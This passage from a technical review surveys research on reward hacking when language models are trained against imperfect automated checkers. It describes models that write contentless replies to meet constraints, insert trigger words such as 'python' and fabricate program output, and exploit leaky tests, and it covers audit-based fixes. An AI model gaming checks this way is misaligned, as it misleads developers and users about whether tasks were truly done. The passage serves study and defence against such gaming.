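A payment to the wrong account would pass the first two checks. A subtler problem is an amount field that appears twice with different values, because the checker might read one and the bank's payment system the other.

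Ray also fuzzed *math-verify*, an existing open-source checker. It accepted all 40 correct answers but also 10 of 60 wrong ones. In all ten, the right number appeared somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer. Whether accepting them is a bug depends on what the developer wants to reward. A stricter checker rejected the ten and still accepted every correct answer, though it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, down from 90. On other data, a checker that parses fewer formats could reject correct answers.

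Ray then ran simple search programs that kept whichever answer templates earned the most reward. On arithmetic, one program reached an average reward of 0.967 with the faulty checker, though only 15.4% of its answers were correct. The templates already included answers that exploited the bugs, so the result doesn't show how quickly a language model would find them. Fuzzing finds only the kinds of bugs that someone thought to test for.

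### Leaky test suites

A bug-free set of tests can still accept wrong programs if it tries too few inputs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how much this matters, with the main hypotheses and analysis preregistered. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 Python problems, using the original tests (about three per problem) to reward one copy and a newer set (about 105 per problem) to reward the other. Zhang repeated this five times, with 400 training steps each time.

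The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points but did little harm to the model. On new problems, the model trained with them scored 0.20 points lower than the model trained with the newer tests, and the difference was unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance to count any difference under 1.5 points as small. Of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the newer ones, 47.57% had confirmed bugs, so many of the extra rewards were wrong.

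Rewarding so many bugs did little damage. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was about the same at the start and end of training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. There seems to have been no trick that worked across many problems, so a wrong program that passed one problem's tests didn't help with the next. A larger model with more training might still find such a trick, and Zhang makes no claim beyond models of this size.

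Zhang also found a way to locate the leaks before training that takes little compute. The untrained model writes 16 programs for each problem, and software counts how many pass the original tests but fail the newer ones. This count predicted which problems would have wrong programs rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fixing those problems may not make the model much better, but it makes the reward a more accurate measure of progress.

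### Constraints met, question unanswered

A reply can pass a checker that works perfectly and still lack most of what the user wanted. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from IFBench, which tests small checkable constraints. Language-model judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required the reply to contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which got full marks from the checker and 2.00 from the judges.

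Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to write worse answers. If a leaderboard reports only constraint scores, a model that ignores the question can therefore rank above one that answers it.

Training on the constraints makes this worse. Yoon and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations, first with the usual reward for satisfying constraints and then with their own method, CALIF. The table gives the averages on IFBench.

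| Training | Constraint score (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Their diagnosis starts from Bayes' rule. If *x* is the request, *c* the constraint and *y* the reply, then

*p(y given x and c) ∝ p(c given x and y) × p(y given x)*

The checker measures the first factor, whether the reply satisfies the constraint, but not the second, how natural the reply would be as an answer to the request alone. An obvious fix is to reward replies that have a high probability under the original model given the request, but this produced repeated phrases, because repetition is very predictable.

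CALIF instead rewards replies whose probability falls within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. Software computes the average log-probability per token of each answer, given only the request. The constrained answer's average is normally the lower limit of the range, and the unconstrained answer's average is the upper limit.

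Suppose the limits are −1.2 and −0.8, and three replies all satisfy the constraint:

- A bare list of numbers, at −3.0, earns the usual reward of 1.
- A proper answer, at −1.0, earns 1 plus a bonus of 0.1.
- A phrase repeated over and over, at −0.2, earns 0.

The bonus looks tiny, but group-relative training magnifies it when every attempt satisfies the constraint and none exceeds the upper limit, because the bonus is then the only difference between their rewards.

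CALIF kept quality at its original level but gained only 7.66 points on constraints, compared with 17.95 for the usual reward. Some of the missing points don't matter, because a bare list of numbers also counts towards the constraint score. On prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and 2.05 with the usual reward. But the upper limit may have prevented some genuine successes. It comes from a single sampled answer, and about half of the original model's ordinary answers would be more probable than that one, so some good replies will get no reward.

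The most convincing evidence that CALIF's benefit extends beyond the measure used in its reward comes from three other benchmarks, which grade replies against detailed rubrics. CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training with the constraint reward alone did so in 14.

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, encountered the same failure while building a model for a company's internal applications. The model, which now handles 116 million requests a month, learned to write minimal replies with no content when it was trained only on checkable constraints. They added a learned reward model and compared each reply's score with the average score of a teacher model's answers to the same prompt. A reply that satisfied the constraints but scored below that average lost some of its reward.

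With this correction, the score on a Russian test of checkable instructions rose from 0.787 to 0.827. Quality on general requests rose from 92.45 to 94.88 on a public test and fell slightly, from 66.00 to 64.34, on the company's own test. CALIF is simpler to run because it needs no reward model or teacher.

The tool-use training by Tsymboi and colleagues had a different flaw. The reward required an exact match with the expected call, and the model learned to make a call whenever it was unsure. Yu's agents did the opposite and stopped using guarded tools. Tsymboi and colleagues kept the same reward but added conversations in which no tool was relevant.

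### Whether a model can trick a proof checker

Some researchers think that automated checkers are safe from this kind of gaming. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker", and that rewards from such programs effectively eliminate the risk. Tan's experiment supports them in a narrow sense, since Dafny correctly verified that the cowbell program met its contract.

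But the contract was wrong, and Srivastava and Aggarwal warn that a model will exploit any gaps in a checker that isn't exhaustive. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible problems, ranging from statements with no real content to statements that nobody could prove. Only 398 of these had a mechanical proof. A developer can reasonably trust a proof checker to verify proofs, but has to check the statements some other way.

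Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that the checker doesn't have to be very accurate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 Python problems while deliberately introducing errors into the test results. In the main experiment, each time the model produced a group of attempts, they reversed all of that group's results with a fixed probability. Without errors, the trained model scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems. It scored within 1 point of that with error rates of up to 20%, and lost about 2 points at 30%. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

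There is a simple reason for this tolerance. Reversing a group's results turns each reward *r* into *1 − r*, which changes the sign of every advantage. If the probability of a reversal is *p* and the correct advantage is *A*, the average advantage is

*(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A*

With 20% errors, the average training signal still points in the right direction but is 0.6 times as strong as it would be without errors. The signal weakens as the error rate rises and falls to zero at 50%.

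The title of the paper by Plesner and colleagues overstates what their experiments can support. At a 20% error rate, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Corrupting individual attempts did more harm than corrupting whole groups, and at a 10% rate it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. When a language model predicted the test results instead, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. A language model's errors aren't random, and Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments don't model a checker's persistent blind spots.

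### Random errors and exploitable ones

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random checker errors with errors a model could learn to trigger. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, starting with a perfect checker and altering it in several ways.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at a moderate rate | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
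| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower, while the model learns to avoid the format |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and mostly kept doing the arithmetic. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output instead of calculating. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

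A low error rate at the start offered no protection. In another test, training could collapse when the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. It only stalled when the checker accepted errors on both sides, even though more wrong answers then passed. This is probably because the right answer is still the safest target when the tolerance is symmetric, whereas a slightly wrong answer is safer when the tolerance is one-sided.

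Gupta and Joshi use a formula that helps to reconcile these findings with the more optimistic ones. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and *b* the share of right answers it rejects. If the errors are random, the average reward for an answer is

*a + (1 − a − b) × (the reward it deserves)*

Subtracting the group's average removes the first *a* and leaves the training signal multiplied by *J = 1 − a − b*. The model learns if *J* is positive, learns nothing if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. When *a* and *b* both equal *p*, *J* is the factor *1 − 2p* from the experiment with reversed groups.

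The formula wrongly predicts almost perfect training for "python". If 1% of the model's wrong answers contain the word at first, *a* is 0.01, *b* is zero and *J* is 0.99. But the model can raise *a* by writing the word more often. An imperfect checker is therefore good enough when the model can't influence the checker's errors and *J* is well above zero. Gupta and Joshi note that even then, random errors can lower the final accuracy if training is short or penalizes drift.

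Zhang's leaky tests are an intermediate case. They accepted the same wrong programs every time, so their errors weren't random, but the model had no general way to trigger them. Before relying on a checker with a known fault, a developer should ask whether a model could learn one habit that exploits the fault on many prompts.

Developers can partly correct for a checker's random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a method from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) that sends about 10% of rejected answers to a second checker, estimates how many were right, and adjusts the training to compensate. When the main checker wrongly rejected certain formats, the method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. In another study, it failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Nobody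 has tested it on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

### Auditing a sample of answers

Reward can rise while accuracy falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines *p* as the share of answers that the checker accepts and *q* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is *p(1 − q)*. If training then raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 and *q* from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward rises, but the share of correct answers falls from 35% to 28%.

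Wrong answers that the checker accepts affect training in proportion to their share of the rewards, so the proportion at the start matters. In a simple simulation, accuracy improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. With 30%, it improved and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't show whether the checker has accepted wrong answers. If two worlds have the same checker, and it accepts only right answers in one but some wrong answers in the other, it still gives the same verdicts in both, so training leaves the same record. A monitor that sees only this record can't tell the two worlds apart, however much the developer logs. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking fewer right ones.

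The developer needs another way to tell which answers are right. Tan did this by reading the programs and comparing them with the English descriptions.

Moya and colleagues turn such audits into a training method. An auditor labels a sample of accepted answers as right or wrong, and each update makes the wrong ones less likely. Before applying this correction, the algorithm removes the part that would change the overall acceptance rate. The acceptance rate still rises as before, so any probability that wrong answers lose goes to right ones.

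In one test of this, a 0.5-billion-parameter model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The checker read only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. After ordinary group-relative training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

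This was an easy case for auditing because there was one obvious shortcut, the model had already practised both the shortcut and the right method, and the labels were perfect. The proof also assumes that the audits cover all the wrong answers the model gives, although the experiment with a quarter of them suggests that partial coverage can be enough when the errors are alike.

Other errors need more checking. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues brought back the perfect checker at intervals, using it every ten steps was enough to turn a stall into a delay. Preventing the collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept writing the trigger.

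A bank couldn't have employees review a quarter of all training attempts, but it could use a slower, more accurate program for most of them. A small audit by people can reveal a common shortcut but easily misses a rare one. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no wrong answers.
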